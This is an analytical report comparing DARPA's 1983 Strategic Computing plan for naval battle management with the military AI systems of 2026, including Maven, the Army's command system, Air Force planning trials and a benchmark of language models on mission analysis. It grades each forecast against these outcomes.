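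Use of the Maven Smart System has grown about as fast as Palantir, the data company that builds it, says it has. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claimed that the number doubled every six months. That rate gives about 50,000 users in January 2026, the figure a senior Pentagon official gave Harper's conference audience, and about 127,000 in late September, when the same official said "over 100,000". Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, use the system for intelligence and operations data, and that its uses now extend to supply and budgeting. Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October. NATO bought a version for its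 operations command in the spring of 2025, about six months after setting out its requirements, which is very quick for an alliance purchase.

The Pentagon signed a five-year Maven contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024, as DefenseScoop reported, and raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with a settled place in the budget, by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army) describes an eight-hour course for operators and plans for Maven to automate tasks from the Command Post Computing Environment, the software that had replaced Command Post of the Future.

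### The Army's next system, and what auditors found missing

Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's attempt to give whole divisions something similar that works on the move. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes the system's four layers. Radios and satellite links carry the data, computers and cloud services store it, a common data layer makes it available in one form, and applications show it to commanders. The shared battlefield map, a key feature, was still in development.

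The tests have grown quickly. In September 2025 the 4th Infantry Division fired live artillery with the system for the first time (Heininger, 2025, *‘It’s about lethal formations’*). In July 2026 the division used it against a dedicated opposing force at Fort Irwin, where the Army had tried out Force XXI 29 years earlier. About 8,900 people took part, the division's commander told AFCEA, a military communications association. The headline of *Army leaders*, the U.S. Army's own account of the trial, calls the system "ready to scale", though the commander said the division would spend the next year refining how it fights with it.

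GAO was less sure about scaling up the system. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but it has no detailed schedule of which units will get the equipment when, and no estimate of the system's lifetime cost. The Army had identified about $3.3 billion of costs through fiscal 2026. Army testers reported early in 2026 that the communications were resilient, although the trial had not stressed them fully, and they postponed tests with jammed or broken links. That is a serious gap for a system meant for war with a strong opponent, because every benefit of shared data depends on the links. The system has been demonstrated convincingly but is not yet in routine use.

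Connecting the services' systems is further behind. Since 2019 the Pentagon has pursued Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a concept under which any sensor could pass targets to any weapon in any service. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that GAO found only piecemeal progress after six years, with the services working largely in isolation. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a later GAO audit, which described a tool for coordinating attacks across the services that languished after a prototype with the command responsible for the Pacific. Maven has made progress partly because it reads data from the older systems without requiring the services to agree on a single system.

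Independent evidence about Maven is scarce. In February 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general finished evaluating how one intelligence agency had integrated it, but the report is secret, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). An earlier inspector general's report, summarised by MeriTalk, found that the Maven team had monitored its contracts successfully but had not documented its approach. Vincent's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* mentions sources who questioned the system's early impact. Most of the public case for Maven therefore rests on statements by its buyers and sellers.

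Officials admitted at the conference Harper covered that they lack secure computing power, since they cannot train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre. Stanley said that the department was very good at the tactical uses but not at connecting them to supply, which would decide a war lasting months. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes specialists building software beside the staff of the US military's transport command during the Iran war, so work on supply had begun, in an improvised way.

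### Software against staffs

The Air Force's trials come closest to a controlled comparison of people and machines at proposing courses of action. The series, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), takes place in Las Vegas. In the 2025 trials, software teams, mostly from companies, had about two weeks to watch battle managers and build a tool for one step of their job. The organisers then compared crews with and without the tools. In May 2026 a follow-up called MASH linked three of these steps.

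| Trial | Task | Speed | Options | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about a problem, such as a target or a plane short of fuel | About seven times faster | Twice as many problems handled, three times as many valid solutions | About the same as people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to known targets | 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | 10, against 3 for people | Officially about the same as people; one tool's were 70% valid |
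| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up a full course of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Several routes and supporting forces per plan | Best tool 97% valid; people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in a row | Five or six taskings in the time of one | More options, no count published by June | Analysis unfinished |

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) describes the format of the first trial, and Breaking Defense reports its results. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, too many for any commander to read, so the volume is useful only if the software also ranks the solutions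 well. According to the same account, one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the programme was more guarded, saying that not all the machines' plans were viable and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Subtle errors take time to find. If an officer needed one minute to check each of the ten options, the eight seconds would become ten minutes, against sixteen for the staff working alone, and most of the speed advantage would be gone. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the general's caution with the enthusiasm of the official press release a few days earlier.

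DASH 3 produced the most striking numbers. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of people's. It also says the tools were up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean about two minutes rather than under one, so the timings are approximate. The 97 and 48 per cent figures compare the best of seven teams' software with typical human performance. Comparing the average tool with the average crew, or the best with the best, would have been fairer.

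The colonel in charge of the experiment gave Breaking Defense further reasons for caution (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The organisers had deliberately given unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, to people who mostly knew air operations. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of briefing beforehand, but under pressure the people forgot or misremembered some of it, while the software could look everything up. The company with the best result had converted every spreadsheet and narrative into a form its tool could process. None of the tools was ready for operations, and drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

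Two weeks is very little time to build software, though, and real wars do confront officers with unfamiliar problems under pressure. It is reasonable to conclude that by 2025 machines could draft valid tactical options faster than a tired crew if someone had first organized the facts. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that a captain in MASH said the team could now do five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken. This was one officer's testimony, and the data were still being analyzed, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

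These trials cannot show that a plan would have worked. Judges rated the options on paper, and no enemy moved units to spoil them, fed the software false reports or cut its communications. Organisers introduced weather manually, by announcing that an airfield had closed. An option can be valid, meaning that the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapons have enough range, and still be what the enemy expects.

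### Language models as planners

Many of the newer tools use large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and can therefore draft, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) was among the first attempts to use one for military planning. The program took a description of the mission and extracts from doctrine, then wrote courses of action that it could revise after a commander's comments. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) reports that the commander could supply text or images and get plans back within seconds. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, where the opponent is very simple compared with an army.

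*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) followed in October 2026 with a harder test. It tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, including one about protecting civilians in Cuba, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail criteria for judging the briefs. A language model graded the briefs after the researchers had checked its verdicts against those of four qualified planners.

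The main score weights items by importance: a vital point is worth 9, an important one 5 and a useful one 2, while each listed mistake subtracts 5 or 9. The score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the points available. For example, if one point of each kind is available, a brief that makes the vital and useful points but also a mistake with a penalty of 5 scores (9 + 2 − 5) / 16, or about 0.38. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.57 and got 62 per cent of the items right.

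Across the main group of models, briefs included 58 per cent of the points that a single document stated outright, 49 per cent of those that required combining several documents, and 33 per cent of those that the writer had to infer. The models did worst on questions about the future, such as what the commander would still need to know before deciding, scoring 31 per cent. Most failures were omissions. One packet named seven partner governments, but the brief had only "willing regional partners", a phrase that would look fine to a reader but that a staff could not plan from. Each brief also contained between three and five of the listed mistakes, often an unconfirmed report treated as fact.

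No human staff took the test, so the 62 per cent score cannot be compared with human performance. The four planners who checked the marking agreed only moderately (0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so even a good human brief might fall well short of full marks. A 3,000-word limit also held the models back somewhat, and stronger models came out in November. Still, the pattern fits the DASH results. Software did very well in Las Vegas when it received clean data and a stated problem, and much less well at working out the problem from a pile of documents. A forecast that machines would propose courses of action was better supported than one that they would understand a commander's situation.

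The Pentagon is still pursuing AI that proposes options to commanders. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported in June on a planned tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps by themselves, amid continuing concern about how to govern them. The commander would still choose among the options the tool offers.

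### Who built the technology

DARPA's planners in 1983 expected the government to pay for the advances that command systems needed, but most of the computer vision and nearly all of the language models came from companies working for civilian markets. Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The U.S. Army chose Anduril, a young weapons and software company, for the common data layer of its new system, working with Palantir and a smaller firm called Raft. In each of the later DASH trials, six of the seven teams came from industry, and the seventh was a small Air Force software team. Delta also began outside industry. It grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a group of Ukrainian volunteers, and the defence ministry later took it on.

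Language models were the last to arrive. In 2023 Palantir published a demonstration of what future products might do, in which an analyst asks an assistant about enemy movements and gets back proposed courses of action. In November 2024 it announced a partnership to put Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on secret networks. Claude then became the language model inside Maven, where users can ask questions about their own documents and build assistants for particular jobs. The models could already read and write from their training on general text, so engineers gave them access to military data and connected them to the map without first having to write tactical rules.

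The Pentagon depends on outside suppliers for its AI models. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which requires defense contractors to remove Claude from their military products, and Anthropic went to court. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor and that connecting another to classified systems took a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for those systems.

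## DARPA's dated plan of 1983 and what it delivered

In October 1983 DARPA set out to build a system for a carrier battle group that was more ambitious than Maven, which lets a user run a whole strike from one screen. The agency gave target years for much of the technology involved. The system was one of three military applications in its Strategic Computing plan, along with a driverless land vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

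### What the battle management system was to do

DARPA's planners described seven jobs.

1. Combine all available data into one picture of the enemy's forces, the group's own forces, the electronic warfare, the strike plan and the weather.
2. Form several hypotheses about what the enemy intends, rank them by likelihood and explain the ranking.
3. Draw up possible courses of action from past experience and from knowledge of both sides.
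4. Run a very fast simulation of each one, compare the outcomes and explain the comparison.
5. Once the commander has chosen, write the operation plan and send it out.
6. Compare events with the simulation and warn when the plan needs changing.
7. After each phase of the fight, revise its own rules in the light of what happened.

If a dozen aircraft approached the carrier, the system might rate an attack as more likely than a feint meant to draw off the fighters, and list its reasons. It would then simulate sending the fighters now, holding them back, or relying on missiles, and score each outcome on protection of the ships, damage to the enemy and compliance with the rules of engagement. If four of the aircraft turned out to be decoys, it would change its own rules to recognise the trick next time.

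The commander would still make the choice, so this was a forecast of decision support. Building a picture of the battle, writing out orders and tracking results are mostly routine work, and SAGE had done simple versions of all three for air defence since 1958. Inferring intent, inventing plans and learning from a battle are harder because they depend on understanding an opponent who is trying to mislead.

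### The dates

The battle management chart in the plan's appendix starts with work already under way on the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where DARPA and the Navy were trying out expert systems and new displays. The next step is an expert system that assesses threats and offers several hypotheses about them, followed by one that also recommends a defensive response and gives rudimentary help with planning strikes. After that, cooperating expert systems plan strikes and evaluate the plans.

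The text gives firmer dates for the commander's language software. By fiscal 1986, programs would understand some typed commands and queries, for instance to a database or a threat-assessment system. By fiscal 1988, they would understand paragraph-length reports on a single subject, such as the air threat. By fiscal 1990, a planning assistant would be able to hold a conversation about the task. By fiscal 1993, a multi-user system would support planning, explain itself and have a "substantive understanding" of streams of text.

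The planners wrote that these lines of language research would eventually combine to provide the full capability that battle management required. A reader in 1983 would therefore have expected a demonstration of the complete system by the end of fiscal 1993, on 30 September 1993. That is the fairest deadline for all seven jobs, and a generous one, since the chart scheduled several of them earlier.

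### Scaling up from the laboratory

DARPA estimated that the system would need 20,000 rules and a computer running at 10 billion instructions per second, 250 to 330 times the speed of the most powerful conventional machines.

The plan explains such numbers most clearly for the land vehicle. A university laboratory had a robot that steered itself along corridors, but it looked at the scene again after every metre, and each look took 15 minutes of computing. A person walks a metre in about 0.7 seconds, roughly 1,300 times faster, so the planners concluded that walking pace would need about a thousand times more computing. They then added more for higher speeds and richer scenes. For navigation, they scaled up to 6,500 rules and 7,000 rule firings a second, compared with 50 to 100 firings a second in existing systems.

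Battle management needed fast computers because its simulations had to run faster than the battle. DARPA's target for expert systems in general was 12,000 rule firings per second, at up to five times real time. Each firing could take tens of thousands of instructions. At 50,000 instructions each, 12,000 firings per second would require 600 million instructions per second, and running five times faster than real time would require 3 billion. The planners expected later rules to be more complicated, so 10 billion instructions per second was a reasonable guess at the speed needed.

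This method works well for speed, because ten times as much arithmetic takes ten times as many operations, but it works badly for knowledge. An average system at the time had 2,000 rules, which make about 2 million pairs that might contradict each other, and 20,000 rules make about 200 million. Most pairs never interact, but the testing still grows much faster than the number of rules. DARPA knew that scaling up could bring surprises, and it chose demanding applications partly to find them early.

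Some of the dates came from bargaining. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman interviewed many of the programme's managers for *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished. They report that Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, and Ronald Ohlander, who ran the AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what the vehicle might achieve and when. Kelly thought the answers far too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected strongly, and the two sides settled on a compromise that Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers considered too hard.

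In its first public test, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour, against an eventual goal of 60. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and the glitter of polished pebbles in low autumn sun disrupted its road-following. Researchers wrote one road-following program after another, because each worked only in certain conditions. A revised plan in 1987 dropped the goal of reconnaissance in changing surroundings, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle soon afterwards. A stretch of 20 per cent can't account for a miss of that size, so the researchers' own estimates were presumably much too hopeful as well.

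### The fleet system at Pearl Harbor

DARPA divided naval battle management into a project ashore and a project afloat. The shore project served Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor and was to consist of five expert systems.

| System | Its job | Progress by the end of 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Monitor the readiness of ships and help assign them | Installed June 1986 and in routine use |
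| CASES | Compare the strength of American and hostile forces | Begun August 1987, nearly a year late |
| CAMPSIM | Simulate the outcome of different courses of action | Not started |
| OPGEN | Write operational plans | Not started |
| STRATUS | Help to develop strategy for the whole theatre | Not started |

The Navy set up a test room near its operational headquarters and fed it the same data that the headquarters received, but isolated it so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Officers tried each prototype and told the developers what was wrong. This gave the programmers a steady supply of real cases and of people who knew the answers, which most builders of expert systems lacked.

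By 1987, according to Roland and Shiman, FRESH was doing in 90 minutes tasks that took the fleet's staff 15 hours. If a destroyer breaks down before an exercise, for example, someone has to find a replacement that has the right equipment, is close enough and can be spared from its own assignment, and then deal with the gap it leaves. A program can do this well because the facts are all in the fleet's records and the work is largely searching and checking. The builders of expert systems recommended this sort of bounded task, with experts who can explain how they do it.

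The tenfold gain measures only speed and doesn't show that the new assignments were better. The figure also came from a programme with an interest in showing success. FRESH's routine use by a working headquarters is stronger evidence of its value. The system cost about $10 million and stayed in service for at least two years. It was closely fitted to the headquarters that first used it, and moving it to the Atlantic Fleet would have required changes to its inputs and outputs.

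But FRESH carried out only a small part of the plan. It kept track of the American side and proposed changes to schedules. A year after FRESH was installed, the developers had not yet begun the systems meant to handle jobs that involved an enemy, such as simulating a campaign.

### The carrier and the Army

The shipboard project came closer to the system in the plan. Carnegie Mellon University built it for the carrier Carl Vinson, continuing its earlier work on shipboard computing. The software was meant to watch for threats to the carrier group and recommend responses, and one component was meant to interview officers and turn their answers into rules. The Navy installed a version early in 1986, tried it in exercises that May, and took an improved version on a six-month deployment to the western Pacific.

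Roland and Shiman report that the system showed promise but could not run in real time. A delay of a few minutes hardly matters for a readiness report, but it does for air defence, because an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 75 kilometres in five minutes.

Secrecy slowed the work further. The university's researchers did not have security clearances and did not want them, so they could not see the knowledge that the Navy put into their system. They made up data by guessing what the real data would look like, and sent a new version of the system twice a year to the Navy's laboratory in San Diego. The laboratory tested it and removed everything secret before sending it back. The researchers therefore saw very little of which rules failed, which builders need to know to improve an expert system. DAML's *John P. Flynn*, a career page for the officer who managed the project at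 DARPA, fairly describes the result as "prototype demonstrations in operational Navy environments".

The programme later added an Army version, AirLand Battle Management, named after the Army's doctrine for a war in Europe. The goal was to cut the time a corps staff needed to prepare a battle plan from three days to two hours. The Army shared the cost and set up teams at several bases to collect expert knowledge. One prototype, which the research company MITRE built for a division at Fort Lewis in Washington State, won enthusiastic reviews. DARPA expected to hand the work over to the Army by 1990. Yet in summing up battle management's achievements, the historians credit it with two expert systems for the Navy, which they say did useful planning and analysis.

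### The Pilot's Associate

The assistant for fighter pilots helps show whether battle management lacked only computing power. Its five expert systems were to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft's condition, assess the situation, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. Together they had to do the work of a small command staff in seconds.

In March 1988 the aircraft company Lockheed demonstrated its version of the Pilot's Associate in a simulator. It handled a stuck fuel valve, changed the mission plan and advised on evasive action. The Good Science Project essay *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that the software took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of simulated flight.

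A factor of six was not alarming in 1988. DARPA had assumed, pessimistically, that conventional machines would get 20 to 30 per cent faster each year, and even at that rate speeds would rise sixfold in seven to ten years. The team had also not yet moved the software to the fastest computers available. After a second successful demonstration in November 1989, the Air Force kept working towards a version that could fly.

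The Pilot's Associate never reached a front-line cockpit. Its five systems each pursued their own goal and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and Lockheed had to invent a way of working out what the pilot was trying to do. The software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the resulting positions. A faster computer would not have solved these problems. DARPA had given the carrier system a larger version of the recognition problem when it asked for the enemy's intentions.

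Hardware reached the speed in the battle management plan about five years before the deadline. By 1988 the second model of the Connection Machine, a computer with about 65,000 simple processors that DARPA had paid the company Thinking Machines to develop, was sustaining between 2 and 10 billion arithmetic operations per second on large problems. The comparison is a little generous, because the machine did best on problems that split into thousands of identical pieces, and applying an expert system's rules is less regular. Still, DARPA's hardware forecast was far more accurate than its software forecast.

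### The language milestones

Roland and Shiman judge from vocabularies and error rates that research on understanding language beat the milestones of 1983. The result for the first milestone supports their judgment. In August 1986, a few weeks before the deadline, the research company BBN's IRUS program was running in the Pearl Harbor test room and answering typed questions about the fleet's ships. Its vocabulary of about 5,000 words included ships' names and naval terms.

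The second milestone did about as well, within narrow limits. In 1986 a program from New York University and the Systems Development Corporation processed real Navy reports of equipment failures. The reports were all about air compressors, a simpler subject than the air threats DARPA had used as an example, but the milestone required understanding within only one domain.

The milestones for 1990 and 1993 are harder to defend, because they described what a system would do rather than the size of its vocabulary. BBN's next program, JANUS, could handle vague queries and took part in an Army demonstration in 1987, but answering a vague question falls short of discussing a plan. For streams of text, DARPA ran contests in the early 1990s called the Message Understanding Conferences, in which programs had to extract facts from news reports, such as who had attacked whom. In 1992 the best programs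 found little more than half of the facts. DARPA's goal for picking key events out of messages had been 95 per cent.

| Claim | Deadline | Kind of reasoning | Grade at the deadline | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs understand some typed commands and queries | 30 September 1986 | Scaling up a demonstration | Right | Right |
| Programs understand paragraph-length reports on one subject | 30 September 1988 | Scaling up a demonstration | Right | Right |
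| A planning assistant holds a conversation about the task | 30 September 1990 | Scaling up a demonstration | Partly right | Right |
| A system for many users supports planning and understands streams of text | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Wrong | Right but late |

The last row gets its grade for 2026 because Maven's users can ask a language model questions about their own documents, and such models can draft plans and revise them after comments. The word "substantive" makes the grade harder to justify, because even the best model left out a lot in the October 2026 test of mission analysis.

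### What was left after 1993

The programme missed some of its planned functions, but it also had less money than planned. The plan's budget was $95 million for fiscal 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and the programme had about $68 million and $104 million to spend, roughly 70 per cent of the two-year total. Part of the 1985 gap arose because DARPA moved its research on a new kind of chip to the missile defence programme. The 1986 cuts, which followed a law that forced reductions across the federal government, slowed the development of parallel computers, and the battle management projects never received some of the machines they had been promised.

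Funding for expert systems rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, before DARPA cut it to $3 million by 1990 because of poor results. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, thought that existing AI programs could not be scaled up, and he compared the effort to rowing to the moon. DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose expert system to which any project could add its own knowledge. Two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, tried to build it and failed, so each application needed its own system.

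By the end, the Navy had two working expert systems, speech and language research was feeding commercial products, and Carnegie Mellon was still driving its own experimental vehicles. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI whom Roland and Shiman quote, wrote that to true experts the expert systems of the 1980s were "little more than sophisticated reminding lists". That is a harsh judgment of a program meant to infer an admiral's intentions, but a staff keeping track of a whole fleet could make good use of such a list.

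### Did DART pay for everything?

The programme's most famous success was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which was not one of its original applications. DART helped American planners schedule the movement of troops and cargo for the Gulf War of 1990–91. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, it handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time and produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks by older methods.

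People often add that DART repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to have" contributed enough to the war to justify the AI spending of the ten-year Strategic Computing programme. The textbook cites a statement by DARPA, which paid for the software, that DART repaid the agency's investment in AI over thirty years. Neither book gives a calculation.

The smaller version of the claim can be roughly checked. DARPA's computing office spent $47 million on AI and robotics in 1987 and less than $31 million in 1989. Ten years at those rates would come to between $300 million and $500 million. The Gulf War cost the United States and its allies about $61 billion, so DART would have had to save less than 1 per cent of that to cover the spending. Better schedules could conceivably have saved that much in ships and flights, since the campaign moved half a million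 American troops halfway round the world.

But nobody has shown that they did. Turning weeks of planning into hours saves staff time, which costs little. Large savings would have to come from avoiding wasted voyages and flights, and the number avoided depends on how planners would have managed without DART. Large amounts of equipment also reached the Gulf, so the older methods plainly worked to some extent. The size of the claimed savings is plausible, but the claim is unsupported, and no forecaster should get credit on the basis of it.

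DARPA's planners did show a little foresight in 1983, when they noted that the technology behind the carrier system would also support logistics management, given different data. They attached no date, so the remark cannot be graded as a prediction, but they picked the right area. Moving cargo is like assigning ships, since planners can work from records and don't have to see through an opponent's deception.

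### Grading the seven jobs

DARPA's 1983 plan promised demonstrations, so this section judges it by the capabilities achieved and counts a prototype that worked on realistic material as a success. All the claims below depend on scaling up a demonstration.

| Claim | Deadline | Kind of reasoning | Grade at the deadline | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine all available data into one picture | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Partly right | Right |
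| Infer, rank and explain the enemy's intentions | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Wrong | Partly right |
| Draw up courses of action | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Partly right | Right |
| Simulate and compare them, with explanations | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Partly right | Partly right |
| Write and send the operation plan | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Wrong | Partly right |
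| Compare events with the simulation and call for a new plan | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Partly right | Partly right |
| Revise its own rules after each phase | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Wrong | Wrong |
| A computer reaches 10 billion instructions per second | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Right | Right |
| About 20,000 rules are enough | 30 September 1993 | Scaling up a demonstration | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |

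The "partly right" grades for 1993 are mostly for work on managing American forces. FRESH combined ships' reports, proposed new assignments and monitored readiness. The carrier system raised alarms about possible threats, which is much less than ranking what the enemy might be trying to do. Nobody built the complete system, so the estimate of 20,000 rules went untested.

The 2026 grades reflect the shared battlefield pictures in Maven and Delta and the Air Force's trials of planning software. Those trials are the weakest evidence for a "right" in the table because they had no live enemy. Simulation remains partly right. Navy fleet commands have used a separate program, the Naval Simulation System, to assess courses of action, but this falls well short of a simulator that runs through each option during a fight and explains which is best. Maven writes and sends the orders for single strikes,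 but staffs still write the plans for larger operations and judge whether those plans are working.

The plan's goal of inferring an enemy's intent is partly met as of 2026. Language models readily produce and explain hypotheses about an enemy, but in the mission analysis test they did worst on questions about the future. The goal of learning after each phase remains unmet. Engineers retrain Maven's vision models on labelled pictures, but public accounts of Maven and Delta describe nothing that rewrites its own tactical knowledge during a battle.

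### Were these forecasts at all?

Defenders of the programme respond to tables like this one by arguing that the applications were meant to advance research. In their view, a demanding goal shows researchers what they still lack, so failing to meet it is part of the method.

DARPA made this argument at the outset, writing in 1983 that each application must exert an effective "pull" on the technology and warning that the choice of applications might change. Two Air Force managers of the Pilot's Associate, whom the Good Science Project quotes, made the same argument in 1991. They wrote that their programme had "often needed nonexistent technology" and that building it had exposed gaps in reasoning under uncertainty, modelling the pilot and testing the software.

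However, the same document makes it hard to treat the goals as mere stimulants. It required each application to be "aggressive but feasible", said that the goals came from credible technical developments, and concluded that they were achievable. It was also a request for money, and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had insisted on the applications because he thought Congress and the armed services would not pay for a general base of technology. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, would have preferred to advance the technology and see what uses turned up. Members of Congress who read the plan had good reason to think that DARPA expected to demonstrate a battle management system.

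The defence also fits any outcome, since a working application proves the forecast right and a failed one exposes useful gaps. A better test is whether the goals advanced research. At Pearl Harbor they did, because BBN had to make its language program handle the words that naval officers use. The land vehicle had the opposite effect. Its contractor, Martin Marietta, faced a public demonstration every few months, so it chose cautious technology that would pass and had little time to try the researchers' new software. Carnegie Mellon's researchers ended up building their own vehicle.

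Kelly set milestones that he knew the researchers considered too hard, so a missed milestone is poor evidence of what they expected. The grades still stand, because officers, contractors and legislators based decisions on the published dates. Roland and Shiman conclude that events favoured Kahn's approach over Cooper's, since the state of the technology determined which applications succeeded. But if Kahn had got his way, the plan would have contained few dated claims about command to grade.

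## What expert panels and fifth-generation authors expected

DARPA extrapolated its dates from laboratory demonstrations, while other forecasters of the 1980s relied on the judgement of experts in computing, war or both. In 1981 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, ranked AI second among the technologies with the most potential to make a tenfold difference to defence in the 1990s, according to War on the Rocks, an online journal on military affairs. A 1960 paper mentions an Air Force study group that thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much problem solving of military significance. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the paper in his review of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

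### The panel of 1983 and 1984

In January 1983 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, asked the board to list the best military uses of AI and future supercomputers. He told the panel to assume that compact, powerful machines would exist by the 1990s, and he wanted the final report by 15 October. The panel finished in December 1984, fourteen months late.

Its chairman was Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had worked with Edward Feigenbaum on DENDRAL, an early expert system for chemistry. The seven other members included Robert Everett, who had helped design the SAGE air defence network and now ran the research company MITRE; Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist who had led the development of IBM's System/360; and three retired senior officers. DARPA sponsored the panel, and one of its programme managers served as secretary, so the members were partly judging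 their sponsor's plan.

The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) lists seven uses with the highest military payoff: warfare simulation, battle management, electronic warfare, autonomous vehicles, missile defence, an assistant for pilots, and logistics. The order doesn't seem to be a ranking, since the body of the report lists the same seven in a different order. The panel's members could not agree on how soon each use might arrive.

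They did agree on how much the technology still had to improve. They contrasted a typical laboratory program with one that people's lives would depend on.

| | Laboratory demonstration | Life-or-death use | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the database | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| Rules | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Time to answer | One day | One second | 86,400 times faster |

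If the computing work grew only in proportion to the number of rules, the machine would have to run 8.6 million times faster. The panel thought parallel computers might provide a speedup of 10,000 times or more. Better programming would then have to provide a further speedup of up to about 860 times, even if the thousandfold growth in facts added no computing work.

The panel worried more about the cost of writing rules than about speed. Until recently, expert systems had cost about $1,000 per rule, so 10,000 rules would cost $10 million and 100,000 would cost $100 million. The panel warned that this could exceed all other hardware and software costs combined, because writing the rules required "a full rational understanding of the human behavior" that the program was meant to copy. The Defense Science Board minutes for July 1983 show that members already thought existing technology limited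 systems to about 1,500 rules, and that the difficulty of getting rules out of experts might prove a tighter limit than computing power.

The panel wrote that expert systems for complex problems might not be worth their cost until programs could take knowledge directly from books, journals and human experts. It recommended building programs that read text and revise their own knowledge. The panel was right that the knowledge would come from text, as it did for Maven's language model, but wrong to expect a program that would turn a manual into rules. It gave no date, so this forecast has no grade.

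### A dispute about dates

Lederberg acknowledged in his covering letter that the members disagreed mainly about when the uses could materialise. Some also feared that optimistic forecasts would distort the next decade's purchases.

The panel members disagreed partly because they were answering two different questions. In June, according to the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Supercomputer Applications Meeting Minutes* (1983), they debated how far ahead to look. Considering only equipment that could be in service within a decade would limit them to technology that already worked and needed only faster computers, while considering anything researchers might demonstrate in the 1990s would give them a much wider range. After discussing this with Robert Kahn, who had conceived DARPA's programme, they chose the wider view. One member could then support battle management as a demonstration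 while another rejected it as equipment, without contradiction. Everett and Brooks, however, also doubted the demonstration.

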